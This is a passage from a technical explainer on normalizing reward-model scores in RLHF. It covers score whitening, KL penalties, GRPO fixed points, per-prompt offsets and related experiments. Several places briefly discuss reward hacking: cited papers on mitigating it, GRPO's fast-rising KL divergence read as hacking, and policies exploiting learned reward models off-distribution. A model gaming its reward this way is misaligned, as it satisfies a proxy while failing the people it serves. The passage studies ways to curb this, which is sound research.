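A falling coefficient is not necessarily harmful. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divided β by the number of the training iteration and got clearly better results than with a constant β. Resetting the reference policy to the current policy at each iteration worked better still. But the schedule for β followed the iteration count, whereas score whitening lowers the coefficient when the scores bunch together. The reward model's errors also tend to account for more of the differences between scores at those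 times.

### One prompt with pass/fail rewards

A reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail makes the effect easy to calculate. At the optimum, r − cD must be the same for every response to the prompt, where c is the effective coefficient. Otherwise the policy could gain by shifting probability towards the responses where it is higher. Training therefore multiplies the probability of every passing response by the same factor, and the odds of passing rise by a factor of e^(1/c). In terms of the log-odds, logit p = log(p/(1 − p)), a starting success rate p₀ leads to

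logit p = logit p₀ + 1/c.

Let p₀ be 0.5. The starting policy's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, so a fixed gain gives c = 0.5β. With whitening, c = β√(p(1 − p)), which changes with the success rate. Suppose each round of training reaches the optimum for the current c, and the code then measures the spread again:

| Round | Fixed gain, β = 1 | Whitening, β = 1 | Fixed gain, β = 4 | Whitening, β = 4 |
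|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.622 | 0.622 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.956 | 0.622 | 0.626 |
| 3 | 0.881 | 0.993 | 0.622 | 0.626 |
| 4 | 0.881 | 0.99999 | 0.622 | 0.626 |

At β = 1, whitening drives the success rate to 1. Each improvement narrows the spread, which lowers the coefficient c and allows further improvement. After three rounds, c has fallen from 0.5 to 0.09. At β = 4, the first step is so small that the spread hardly changes, and the success rate levels off almost where it does with the fixed gain.

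The change between these outcomes is abrupt, and for p₀ = 0.5 it comes at β ≈ 1.51. Whitening settles at 0.855 when β is 1.6 but goes to 1 when β is 1.5. The fixed gain gives 0.777 and 0.791 for the same settings.

The spread vanishes here because a pass/fail reward has a ceiling, but raw scores from a reward model need not behave this way. If a prompt's scores under the starting policy were exactly normal, the optimum would raise their mean without changing their standard deviation, and both methods would end at the same policy. The running example lies between these cases, since its spread halves.

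### Fixed points in GRPO

The same recursion appears in the literature on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a DeepSeek algorithm that has no value function. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and whitens their rewards within the group. The original version subtracts the KL penalty afterwards, in the loss.

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analysed this procedure for pass/fail rewards and derived

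logit p_next = logit p₀ + 1 / (β√(p(1 − p) + ε)),

where ε is a small constant that stops the divisor from reaching zero. With the value of 0.00001 used for the paper's plots, the effective coefficient can't fall below about 0.003β.

Mroueh proved that every fixed point, meaning a success rate that the recursion leaves unchanged, is higher than the starting policy's success rate. There can be several, and a success rate of 1 is almost always one of them. The recursion converges to a fixed point p* from nearby if

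β > p*(1 − p*) |2p* − 1| / (2[p*(1 − p*) + ε]^(3/2)).

For the fixed point at 0.626, the right-hand side is 0.26, so β = 4 meets the condition easily.

The recursion can fail to converge when successes are rare, as Mroueh found with β = 5 and a starting success rate of 0.001. The formula gives a success rate of 0.35 after one round, 0.0015 after two and 0.14 after three. When almost every response fails, the spread of rewards is tiny and the penalty has little effect, so the success rate jumps. The jump widens the spread, which strengthens the penalty and brings the next optimum back close to the starting policy.

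The analysis assumes that each round reaches its exact optimum and that nothing limits the size of an update, but real training takes a few gradient steps per round. Mroueh shows that the success rate still ends near the fixed point if the accumulated errors stay small. Mroueh also tested the theory by training a Qwen model with 500 million parameters on grade-school mathematics problems, with β = 0.1. Average success on 1,319 test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. The success rate rose quickly to 1 on some questions, oscillated on others, and hardly changed on those the model had never solved.

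This test can't distinguish whitening from a fixed scale because β was so small. If the starting policy solves a question once in 50 attempts, the optimal policy solves it with probability 0.998 when β is 0.1, even with an unscaled pass/fail reward. The two methods give clearly different results only when β is far above its usual values, at least if training has time to reach the optimum.

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, reached the same expression for the coefficient, βσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards under the current policy. They also found that the form of the penalty changes where training ends. GRPO estimates the KL divergence from each sampled response as

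π_start/π − log(π_start/π) − 1.

The average of this estimate is right, but its gradient matches the KL divergence taken in the opposite direction, from the starting policy to the current one. That divergence grows without limit as the policy abandons responses the starting policy would have written. In the limit of large groups, the final success rate is then

p = (2β²p₀ + 1 + √(1 + 4β²p₀(1 − p₀))) / (2(1 + β²)).

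For p₀ = 0.5 and β = 1, this gives a success rate of 0.854, whereas the ordinary KL penalty lets it rise to 1. At β = 4 it gives 0.621. The runaway therefore requires both whitening and a penalty that stays finite as failures disappear.

With the ordinary KL penalty, Vojnovic and Yun found that a large β produces two balance points. In the example with β = 4, they are at 0.626 and 0.9985. The upper one is unstable, so a policy slightly below it falls back to 0.626 and one slightly above it goes on to 1.

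At the settings people use, neither form of the penalty constrains the final policy much. Vojnovic and Yun cite a default β of 0.04 in Hugging Face's GRPO software. At that value, their formula gives a final success rate of at least 0.998 for any prompt the starting policy has any chance of solving.

### When a batch contains many prompts

Score whitening in PPO usually computes the standard deviation s over the whole batch, which contains many prompts. The batch variance is therefore the average variance within prompts plus the variance of the prompts' mean scores. The second part remains even if the policy gives each prompt responses that all get the same score. If differences between prompts account for half of the improved policy's variance of 0.64, s can't fall below 0.57 while those differences last, and the effective KL coefficient can't fall below 0.028.

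Such differences can stop the runaway entirely. Suppose half the prompts in a batch start with a success rate of 0.5 and the policy can never solve the other half. With β = 1, the success rate on the solvable prompts rises to 0.910 in the first round of whitening, then falls to 0.882 and stays there. A fixed gain computed from the same starting batch would leave it at 0.910. Whitening restrains the policy slightly more than the fixed gain because the spread of the batch's rewards grows from 0.43 to 0.50 as the policy improves.

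GRPO lacks this protection because it divides by the spread of scores across a single prompt's responses. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) compares the two divisors and notes that only the per-prompt one adapts to each prompt. The effective KL coefficient therefore differs from prompt to prompt, and it is lowest for prompts that the policy nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

*Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) calculates that if the code standardizes a prompt's pass/fail rewards under the starting policy, the KL divergence from that policy to the optimum is about 1/(2β²), whatever the success rate p. Unscaled rewards give about p(1 − p)/(2β²). At β = 4, standardized rewards allow roughly 0.03 nats for every prompt, while unscaled ones allow 0.008 at a success rate of 0.5 and 0.003 at 0.1. Both formulas keep only the leading term of a series, so they become inaccurate when β is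 small or p is close to 0 or 1.

### Putting the penalty in before group whitening

One possible fix for GRPO's moving coefficient is to deduct the KL penalty from the rewards before whitening them, so that the same number divides both, as in token-reward whitening. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* on about 12,000 mathematics problems with three Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters, and all three runs collapsed. When they put the penalty in the loss instead, the share of MATH500 benchmark problems that the 4-billion-parameter model solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 71% to 91%.

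Yao and colleagues explain the failure by what GRPO optimizes. For pass/fail rewards, whitening makes the policy climb 2 arcsin √p instead of p. The slope of that function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is the gain that whitening applies to the reward. They want the KL penalty to stay outside this gain. Putting it in before whitening applies a gain to both and also makes the gain depend on β, because the variance becomes

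p(1 − p) − 2β Cov(r, D) + β² Var(D).

This formula suggests a more concrete cause, which is that in some groups every response passes or every response fails. Only the term β² Var(D) is then left, and whitening turns each reward into −(D − mean of D) divided by the standard deviation of D. Because β cancels, the policy gets full-sized rewards only for staying close to the starting policy, however small β is. The 2019 code largely avoids this because it whitens a whole batch at once, and the scores in a batch are rarely all the same.

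Yao and colleagues' own method first whitens the pass/fail rewards, dividing by their spread for each prompt. For each token, it then sums the log-probability differences from that token to the end of the response, multiplies the sum by β, and subtracts the result from the token's advantage. This is in effect score whitening followed by PPO's per-token penalty. The 30-billion-parameter model scored 96% on MATH500 with this method and 90% with the penalty in the loss. The smaller models' results were mixed across six benchmarks.

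Some developers set β to zero, which leaves no penalty to balance against the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites large training runs that succeeded with no explicit KL penalty. Those runs trained models to reason, and one of them used rule-based rewards. A learned reward model is easier to exploit on text far from its training data, so these successes are weaker evidence that RLHF can do without the penalty.

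### Llama 2's reason for whitening

Meta's developers whitened the final scores when they trained the Llama 2 chat models in 2023. They said this made training more stable and balanced the scores properly against the KL penalty.

The scores needed some rescaling because they came from two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness. The code used the safety score if the prompt was tagged for safety or the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Both scores were between 0 and 1, so the code converted them to log-odds, which spreads out values near the ends. For example, 0.98 and 0.99 become 3.89 and 4.60. The code then whitened the result and subtracted the KL penalty, with β = 0.01 for the 7 and 13 billion parameter models and 0.005 for the 34 and 70 billion parameter models.

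The reason holds for the start of a run. Whitening puts β in units of standard deviations of reward per nat, so the same value means roughly the same thing for any reward model. Multiplying the scores by a fixed gain would do this equally well. Meta's description doesn't specify whether it recomputed the statistics on every batch. If it did, the KL penalty stayed in proportion only to the current spread of scores. With the running example's numbers and β = 0.01, the effective coefficient would fall from 0.016 to 0.008 raw points per nat as the spread narrowed. Meta published no comparison with unwhitened scores or with scores normalized by frozen statistics, so its claim about stability is untested. The runs were also short, at 200 to 400 batches of 512 responses, and the developers used held-out prompts to decide when to stop.

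### An adaptive KL coefficient

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. A constant effective coefficient therefore doesn't guarantee a constant distance from the starting policy. For some experiments they let the code adjust β after every batch to reach a chosen KL divergence:

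e = clip((KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2)

β_next = β × (1 + 0.1 × e).

The clipping limits each change in β to 2%. Hugging Face gives a KL target of 6 nats for the style tasks, where β started at 0.15. The code multiplies the error by the number of steps divided by 10,000. For a batch of 1,024 responses, this factor is 0.102, close to the 0.1 in the formula.

This controller compensates for most changes in the scale of the scores. As score whitening lowers the effective coefficient in the running example, the policy moves further from the starting policy, the KL divergence exceeds its target, and the controller raises β. When the spread falls from 1.6 to 0.8, β has to double to compensate. At 2% per batch, that takes 35 batches, while a summarization run from 2019 had about 3,900. The controller should keep up easily, and a run with score whitening should stay about as close to the starting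 policy as one with a fixed gain.

The controller also hides mistakes. Suppose a bug halves the fixed gain from 0.625 to 0.3125. With a constant β of 0.15, the effective coefficient would double from 0.24 to 0.48 raw points per nat, and the bug would show up as an unusually low KL divergence. With the controller, β could fall to 0.075 within about 35 batches and bring the effective coefficient back to 0.24. The KL curve would then look normal, and the clearest remaining sign of the bug would be the low value of β.

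The controller adjusts a single β using the average KL divergence, so it can't correct differences between prompts. If the code whitens each prompt's rewards separately, some prompts can still have a much weaker penalty than others while the average KL divergence stays on target.

Developers who use the controller should log both β and the number that divides the raw scores. Their product is the effective coefficient, which developers can compare between runs with different normalization. For example, β = 0.05 with a frozen divisor of 1.6 and β = 0.10 with a batch standard deviation of 0.8 both give a penalty of 0.08 raw points per nat.

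## Score offsets that differ between prompts

Normalizing with a frozen bias or a batch mean subtracts the same number from every score in a batch, regardless of the prompt. But the Bradley-Terry loss leaves each prompt's scores free to shift by a separate constant, called the prompt offset. A reward model can therefore score every response to one prompt ten points above every response to another without fitting the comparisons any worse. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that a reward model is a proxy and doesn't measure quality on an absolute scale.

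### Two prompts in one batch

Suppose a batch contains two responses to each of two prompts. The responses to prompt A score 6 and 4, and those to prompt B score −4 and −6. Both gaps are two points, so people should prefer the higher-scoring response 88% of the time for either prompt. The batch has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5.1. This table uses the fixed constants from the running example, g = 0.625 and b = −1.25.

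| Response | Raw score | Fixed gain and bias | Score whitening | Raw score minus the prompt's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, better | 6 | 2.50 | 1.18 | +1 |
| A, worse | 4 | 1.25 | 0.78 | −1 |
| B, better | −4 | −3.75 | −0.78 | +1 |
| B, worse | −6 | −5.00 | −1.18 | −1 |

Without a per-prompt baseline, both methods reinforce the worse answer to A and discourage the better answer to B. The useful part of the whitened reward is its difference from the prompt's own average, which is only ±0.2.

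A prompt offset doesn't depend on the response chosen, so it acts as a baseline and leaves the expected update correct, but it adds noise. PPO usually samples one response per prompt, so the policy would become more likely to repeat whichever answer to A it happened to sample. The mean squared raw score is 26 in this example, compared with 1 after subtracting each prompt's mean, so the updates are 26 times as noisy.

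PPO's value function takes the prompt as input, so it can learn to predict 5 for A and −5 for B. Algorithms without a value function, such as REINFORCE++, must get per-prompt baselines another way. But even a perfect value function leaves two problems.

Score offsets that differ between prompts can strengthen the KL penalty relative to the reward. When score whitening divides by 5.1 but the scores for each prompt vary by only 1, the effective KL coefficient is 5.1β instead of β. A fixed gain has the same problem if the developer set it from the spread of starting-policy samples with similar offsets.

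Score offsets between prompts also cause problems with any fixed reward or clipping limit. If the code assigns unfinished responses a reward of −1 after whitening, the worse answer to B would get a higher reward if it were unfinished, while any answer to A would lose at least 1.78.

### PPO and equivalent rewards

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt:

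r(y|x) − r′(y|x) = δ(x).

They call an algorithm invariant if two equivalent rewards always produce identical policy updates from the same prompts and responses. They prove that PPO is not invariant when it starts from the same value function for both rewards.

The proof shows that the offset has the same effect on the advantage calculation as a value function whose predictions are too low by δ. With λ = 0.95 and a 24-token response, A's offset of 5 adds 5 to the last token's advantage and 1.5 to the first token's, while the real difference in quality contributes only ±1.

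For a one-token response, the update stays the same only if the value function's prediction also rises by δ(x). The theorem therefore applies when the value function is untrained or lags behind the offsets. Once the value function has learned the offsets, PPO's updates no longer depend on them, apart from the effects of rescaling and clipping.

However, prompt offsets may be harder to learn than a rising average. Every batch contains information about the overall average, but the value function has to predict a new prompt's offset from its text.

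Wu and colleagues designed an algorithm called P3O that avoids the problem. It samples two responses to each prompt and, before importance weights and clipping, follows the gradient

½ (r(y₁|x) − r(y₂|x)) ∇log(π(y₁|x) / π(y₂|x)).

The offset cancels in the first bracket, so prompts A and B both give a difference of 2. P3O needs no value function.

On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogues, GPT-4 preferred P3O's responses to PPO's 57.0% of the time. That result doesn't isolate the effect of invariance, because the two policies differed in other ways:

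| | P3O | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the starting policy | 9.8 | 7.0 |
| Average response length (tokens) | 80 | 109 |
| Prompts seen, for the same number of responses | Half as many | Twice as many |
| Unit of the policy update | Whole response | Token |

P3O's higher reward may be partly due to its greater distance from the starting policy. However, Wu and colleagues tuned the learning rate for PPO and reused it for P3O, which should have favoured PPO.

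They also tested an online version of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of responses that the reward model has ranked. DPO is invariant too, yet GPT-4 preferred it to P3O only 45.4% of the time, so invariance can't explain all the differences between the algorithms. None of their experiments tested the effect of offsets directly by adding a random constant to each prompt's scores and comparing PPO runs with and without the constants.

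### How much scores vary between prompts

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measures the share of score variance that lies between prompts. The paper is about using reward models to select training data, but the measurement also matters for reinforcement learning.

On HelpSteer2, a public set of rated responses, the share ranged from 34% to 64% across six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For human ratings of the same responses, it was −1%, which is zero within the margin of error. On the older HelpSteer set, the share ranged from 45% to 65% across eighteen models, compared with 26% for human ratings.

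Razin and colleagues found similar proportions on responses from the policies they were about to train. They scaled each reward model's scores to a total variance of 1. For the five reward models they trained themselves, the average variance within a prompt was 0.31 to 0.63, which leaves 37% to 69% of the variance between prompts. For public reward models scoring responses from instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 policies, the variance within a prompt was 0.25 to 0.34.

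These shares give a rough estimate of the effect on the KL penalty. If a share ρ of the variance lies between prompts, the overall standard deviation is 1/√(1 − ρ) times the typical standard deviation within a prompt. Dividing scores by the overall standard deviation instead of the within-prompt one therefore makes the penalty 1.2 times as strong at ρ = 0.34, 1.7 times at 0.64 and twice as strong at 0.75.

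Some of this variation reflects real differences in quality, because a policy answers some prompts better than others. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this by selecting the top 30% of HelpSteer responses across all prompts, once by raw score and once after subtracting from each score the mean score of twelve separately generated responses to the same prompt. Selection by raw score raised the average human rating from 2.83 to between 3.20 and 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4. The subtraction can't change the ranking within a prompt, but it lowered the average rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points, which was more than half of the gain for some reward models.

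The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't require offsets to carry such information. They probably carry it because a network that has learned to recognize a poor answer to one prompt also gives low scores to poor answers to other prompts. Other offsets look more like errors. On single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts, every reward model scored responses to the longer prompts lower on average, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, while human ratings hardly differed.

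Both kinds of offset are unwanted in reinforcement learning. The policy has no control over which prompts it gets, so information that its answers to A are better than its answers to B doesn't help it improve. The loss in the selection experiment is a reason to keep the offsets when filtering data across prompts, but not when training a policy.

The offsets seem hard to predict. In the same study, linear models that used the Qwen3-8B base model's internal representation of a prompt explained only 11% to 40% of the variance in average scores on unseen prompts. A value function should do better because it trains on far more data and also receives the response as input while it is being generated, but it may not remove the offsets completely.

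### Prompts with different spreads

A reward model's scores can also vary much less on some prompts than on others. Razin and colleagues built an extreme case to show that a perfectly accurate reward model can still train a policy poorly. They used the scores of ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as the true reward. They then created a second reward model by multiplying those scores by 0.001 on half the prompts, which left every ranking correct.

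They then normalized each reward model's scores with a fixed mean and standard deviation, measured on 5,000 responses from the starting policy (ten for each of 500 prompts). After normalization, the variance of scores within a prompt averaged 0.111 for the altered model and 0.256 for the true reward.

The policy, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, learned more slowly from the altered reward model than from less accurate ones. Across all the reward models, the variance within prompts correlated at 0.98 with the increase in the training reward after one epoch, and at 0.83 with the increase in the true reward. The corresponding correlations for accuracy on the starting policy's responses were −0.76 and −0.28. High variance isn't enough for a long run, however, because the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell with the less accurate models.

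Rescaling all scores together can't repair the altered model. The half of the prompts with unaltered scores supplies nearly all of the 0.111 variance, so the variance on those prompts is about 0.22 and the standard deviation about 0.47. On the other half, the standard deviation is roughly 0.0005. With the KL coefficient of 0.05 used in these runs, the penalty for a difference of just 0.01 nats exceeds the reward gained from a response that is one standard deviation better, so there is almost no net reward for changing the policy on these prompts. A scale factor large enough to fix them would also multiply the rewards on the other prompts by a thousand.

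Razin and colleagues also tried dividing scores by the square root of the average variance within prompts, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. Offsets between prompts don't affect this divisor, but it is still the same for every prompt. The relationship between variance and learning speed persisted.

Subtracting a per-prompt baseline doesn't help either. These runs already subtracted one, because they used RLOO, which subtracts the score of the other response to the same prompt. Dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation, as GRPO does, would restore the lost differences but would also magnify the reward model's errors on prompts where all the responses are about equally good.

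### Subtracting the mean of several responses

One way to remove the offsets is to sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy and subtract from each response's score the mean score of the others. The offset cancels exactly, and this baseline adjusts as the policy improves. For prompts A and B, the better answer gets +2 raw points and the worse answer gets −2.

The cost is fewer prompts per batch. A batch of 512 responses covers 512 prompts with one response each, but only 128 with four each. The mean of a few responses is also a noisy baseline. Suppose again that half of the starting policy's variance of 2.56 lies between prompts. The mean squared reward after subtraction is then:

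| Baseline | Mean squared reward (raw points squared) |
|---|---|
| Batch mean | 2.56 |
| The other response, two per prompt | 2.56 |
| Mean of the other three, four per prompt | 1.71 |
| Mean of the other seven, eight per prompt | 1.46 |
| Exact mean for the prompt | 1.28 |

With two responses per prompt, the noise in the baseline cancels the benefit of removing the offset. Using pairs is worthwhile only if more than half of the variance is between prompts, or if the developer also wants to avoid using a value function.

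### Storing a reference score for each prompt

The alternative is to measure each prompt's offset once, before training. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sample k responses per prompt from the starting policy, score them and store the mean score. During PPO, they subtract this mean from the score of each new response to the same prompt.

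A developer can use the same samples to set a gain that leaves out the offsets:

```python
scores = raw_scores.view(num_prompts, k)   # starting policy, k at least 2
reference = scores.mean(dim=1)             # one number per prompt
gain = 1.0 / scores.var(dim=1).mean().sqrt()

# during training
reward = gain * (new_score - reference[prompt_id])
```

If half the variance in the running example is between prompts, the typical standard deviation within a prompt is 1.13, so the gain is 0.88 instead of 0.625. The effective KL coefficient falls from 1.6β to 1.13β, so a developer has to raise β by about 40% to keep the old balance.

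Stored references leave room in the batch for more prompts, but they require k extra responses for every prompt in the training set. At the start of training, the mean squared reward is 1.60 with four references. With one, it is 2.56, which is no better than subtracting the batch mean. The error in a reference stays the same for the whole run, so it becomes a new, smaller prompt offset.

A stored reference, like a frozen bias, doesn't change as the policy trains. If the mean raw score rises from 2.0 to 6.8, the average response ends up 4.8 points above its reference. Some prompts will improve more than others, so the value function still has to learn a different average for each prompt. Subtracting the mean score of the current responses to each prompt is more like score whitening, and keeps each prompt's average reward at zero.

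Experimental results are mixed on whether the subtraction helps PPO. Shen and colleagues compared their method with ordinary PPO using Llama 7B policies. On harmlessness prompts, their method won 32% of cases and PPO won 15% under human-assisted judging, with the rest ties. On summarization, judged by GPT-4, their method won 39% of cases and PPO won 12%.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, found no change in PPO's results when they only subtracted a per-prompt reference score. They point out that the subtraction leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so any benefit must come from its effect on training.

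Two differences between the experiments may explain the disagreement. Wang and colleagues trained on 640,000 responses to roughly 22,000 prompts, so the value function could learn each offset from about 29 responses. They also compared policies over a range of KL divergences. Shen and colleagues divided rewards by a running standard deviation, which shrinks when the offsets are removed. If they divided before applying the KL penalty, their method also weakened the penalty relative to the rewards, which could account for some of the gain.

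### When the reward is a curve

Reference scores matter more if the code applies a nonlinear function to the scores, because then an offset changes the optimal policy. Wang and colleagues use

log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)),

which rises almost in a straight line below the reference and flattens above it. This discourages the policy from chasing very high scores.

Without the reference, the two responses to prompt A would get −0.002 and −0.018, and those to prompt B −4.02 and −6.00, so the policy would have almost no incentive to improve on A. With references of 5 and −5, both prompts give −0.31 for the better response and −1.31 for the worse one. Consistent with this, in tests on helpfulness the curve did worse than the raw scores with a constant reference of 0 and better with per-prompt references.

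Their reference for helpfulness was the 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores for the prompt. To estimate it, they sampled 64 responses per prompt and trained two models to predict the mean and standard deviation of the scores from the prompt. This takes more computation than storing a mean, but the predictors also work for new prompts. For harmlessness, they used the score of a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that".

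*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) proposes a related reward, the average of σ(r − r_ref) over M reference responses. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this is the predicted chance of beating a randomly chosen reference. It removes the offset and keeps every reward between 0 and 1, but as the policy improves, the same gain in raw score adds less to the reward. With a single reference scored 2.0, raising a raw score from 2.0 to 2.8 adds 0.19 to the reward, while raising it from 6.8 to 7.6 adds 0.004.

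### Limiting offsets in the reward model

Developers can also discourage offsets while training the reward model. Razin and colleagues used an option in Hugging Face's training library that penalizes the squared sum of the two scores in each pair. With their weight of 0.01, scores of 6 and 4 add 1.0 to the loss, while scores of 1 and −1 add nothing. An offset of one point adds only 0.04, so the penalty mainly prevents large offsets. Differences between prompts still accounted for 37% to 69% of the variance in their reward models' scores.

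Absolute ratings, unlike comparisons, can determine the offsets. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained reward models on groups of rated responses, with and without a term that matches each prompt's mean score to its mean rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained with this term selected responses rated 0.12 points higher across prompts but ranked responses within prompts slightly less accurately (75.3% against 76.1%). The method requires ratings that are comparable between prompts, which are hard to get because labelers struggle to score consistently.

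## Experiments and library settings that bear on the choice

No published experiment, including those from 2026, seems to compare frozen, running and per-batch statistics with everything else held equal. Researchers have instead varied related choices, such as whether to whiten token rewards in summarization, whether the algorithm cancels prompt offsets (as P3O does) and which segments they use to compute the normalization constants. Other experiments come closer to this comparison, but most also change something else.

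### Running statistics and clipping in 2023

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) tested many of PPO's optional steps on one setup. The policy was a Chinese language model with 7 billion parameters. It trained on 8,000 harmlessness prompts and 20,000 helpfulness prompts, with 128 responses per batch and minibatches of 32.

One test divided the rewards by the standard deviation of their rolling discounted sum, the reward scaling that Engstrom and colleagues had found necessary for simulated robots. Training went similarly with and without it. These runs seem to have had no KL penalty, because the study introduces the penalty later as a separate remedy. Without a penalty to balance against the score, rescaling the rewards mainly changes the size of the updates, so the result is weak evidence about runs with one.

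In another test, Zheng and colleagues standardized the rewards and clipped them between −δ and δ. Tight limits kept training stable for a while. With looser limits, the policy changed more and reached higher rewards in the second half of the run, but human evaluation did not improve to match. Even with δ = 0.3, the training metrics kept rising, and they expected such runs to eventually collapse into repetitive patterns.

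A limit of 0.3 discards most of the information in the scores. If whitened scores are roughly normal, 76% of responses receive exactly +0.3 or −0.3. With the running example's frozen constants, practically every response from the improved policy would receive +0.3.

Clipping the advantages had much the same effect as clipping the rewards. The study recommended constraining instability at the reward level, using a relaxed limit combined with other constraints. It found that a KL penalty with β = 0.05 was critical for long runs.

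Its final recipe, PPO-max, standardizes each batch with the mean and variance of past rewards, clips the result and then adds the KL penalty. Training stayed stable for 10,000 steps. On English harmlessness prompts, human judges preferred the trained model 62% of the time and the supervised model 5% of the time. But PPO-max also trains the value function in advance, clips gradients and mixes in ordinary language-model training, so these results don't isolate the effect of the running statistics.

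### One prompt's responses or the whole batch

Later studies mostly concern algorithms without a value function. They compare computing the standard deviation over one prompt's responses, as in GRPO, with computing it over the whole batch. Both options recompute it at every step, unlike a scale factor that is set once and kept fixed.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, argue for the whole batch. For each token, their algorithm takes the response's score and subtracts the KL penalties from that token to the end:

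A_t = score − β × (KL_t + KL_{t+1} + … + KL_T).

It then whitens these advantages over the batch. This divides the score and the penalties by the same number, so the effective KL coefficient stays at β.

They make three objections to per-prompt whitening. A response's own score affects the standard deviation that divides it, which biases the update. The policy can overfit to individual prompts. And if all the responses to a prompt score about the same, the divisor approaches zero and the advantages explode. The last objection is overstated. Whitening can magnify tiny differences, but a whitened score among four responses can't exceed √3, or about 1.73.

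The test on general instructions used a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, 20,000 prompts and a reward model trained on about 700,000 comparisons. ReMax, one of the alternatives, subtracts the score of a second response, which the policy generates by always choosing its most likely token.

| Algorithm | Responses per prompt | Arena-Hard score | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | 1 | 46.7 | 832 |
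| GRPO | 4 | 46.8 | 860 |
| RLOO | 4 | 44.6 | 866 |
| ReMax | 2 | 45.1 | 805 |

REINFORCE++ and GRPO tied, but GRPO's KL divergence rose much faster. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign of reward hacking caused by per-prompt whitening. The placement of the KL penalty could also explain the faster rise, since GRPO normally applies the penalty after whitening. The two methods also differed in the number of responses per prompt.

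The largest gap came from a deliberately tiny training set of 30 problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. On the first attempt, GRPO solved 95% of these training problems but none of the 2025 problems, while REINFORCE++ solved 71% of the training problems and 2.5% of the 2025 problems. With 16 attempts at each 2025 problem, REINFORCE++ solved 40% and GRPO solved 0.4%. A first-attempt rate of 2.5% implies an expected rate of at most 33% in 16 attempts, so luck probably played some part. GRPO's overfitting is still striking, but few developers train on 30 prompts.

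The differences shrank with more data. After training on the MATH dataset, REINFORCE++ scored 21.0% on AIME 2024 and GRPO 19.0%, while GRPO scored 73% on MATH-500 and REINFORCE++ 72%. REINFORCE++ averaged 62.1 on logic puzzles and GRPO 55.7, and most of REINFORCE++'s advantage was on harder puzzles.

A variant of REINFORCE++ first subtracts the prompt's mean reward and then whitens over the batch. On mathematics problems that required writing Python code, it averaged 24.1%, against 22.6% for GRPO and 21.9% for PPO. The variant also estimates the KL penalty differently from GRPO, so its 1.5-point lead over GRPO may not come from the divisor.

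*Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on training a reasoning model, compared whitening advantages within a minibatch, whitening them within each prompt's group, and not whitening them. It found no significant difference in test performance or in the growth of response length. Mistral's researchers chose minibatch whitening because per-prompt whitening gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions.

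*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) compared per-prompt and whole-batch statistics on Qwen3 models and recommends taking the mean from each prompt and the standard deviation from the batch. According to Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, this method outperformed GRPO and one of its variants when combined with a loss averaged over all tokens. Because that combination changes both the normalization and the loss, the result doesn't isolate the effect of normalization. Hu and colleagues also cite a larger study, ScaleRL, which used 16,000 GPU-hours and found whole-batch whitening only slightly better than per-prompt whitening.

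*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) comes closest to testing a fixed scaling factor. It compares two ways of training a 7-billion-parameter model, both of which subtract each prompt's mean reward. One then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, while the other multiplies it by 6. Training and validation rewards both rose faster and peaked higher with the fixed factor.

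The paper's explanation is that its rewards measure degrees of quality, so dividing by the spread discards useful information about size. A pass/fail reward has less of this information to lose. But multiplying by 6 is the same as dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.17. If the real spread was usually larger, the fixed factor also produced larger advantages, which could have sped up learning by itself. The run, which the paper calls diagnostic, also used a different reward evaluator from the main experiments. The mean still came from current responses, so the experiment doesn't test a frozen bias.

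### Statistics accumulated over training

*DCPO* (Yang, Dou and colleagues, 2025) uses a compromise between frozen and per-batch statistics, keeping the statistics of all the responses generated so far for each prompt. It does this because a group of responses that all pass or all fail has no spread, so GRPO gives every response an advantage of zero and learns nothing from the group.

On the i-th visit to a prompt, let A_new be a response's reward whitened with the current group's statistics, and A_total the same reward whitened with the accumulated ones. The method computes two averages,

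S_new = ((i − 1) × A_new + A_total) / i and S_total = (A_new + (i − 1) × A_total) / i,

and uses whichever is closer to zero.

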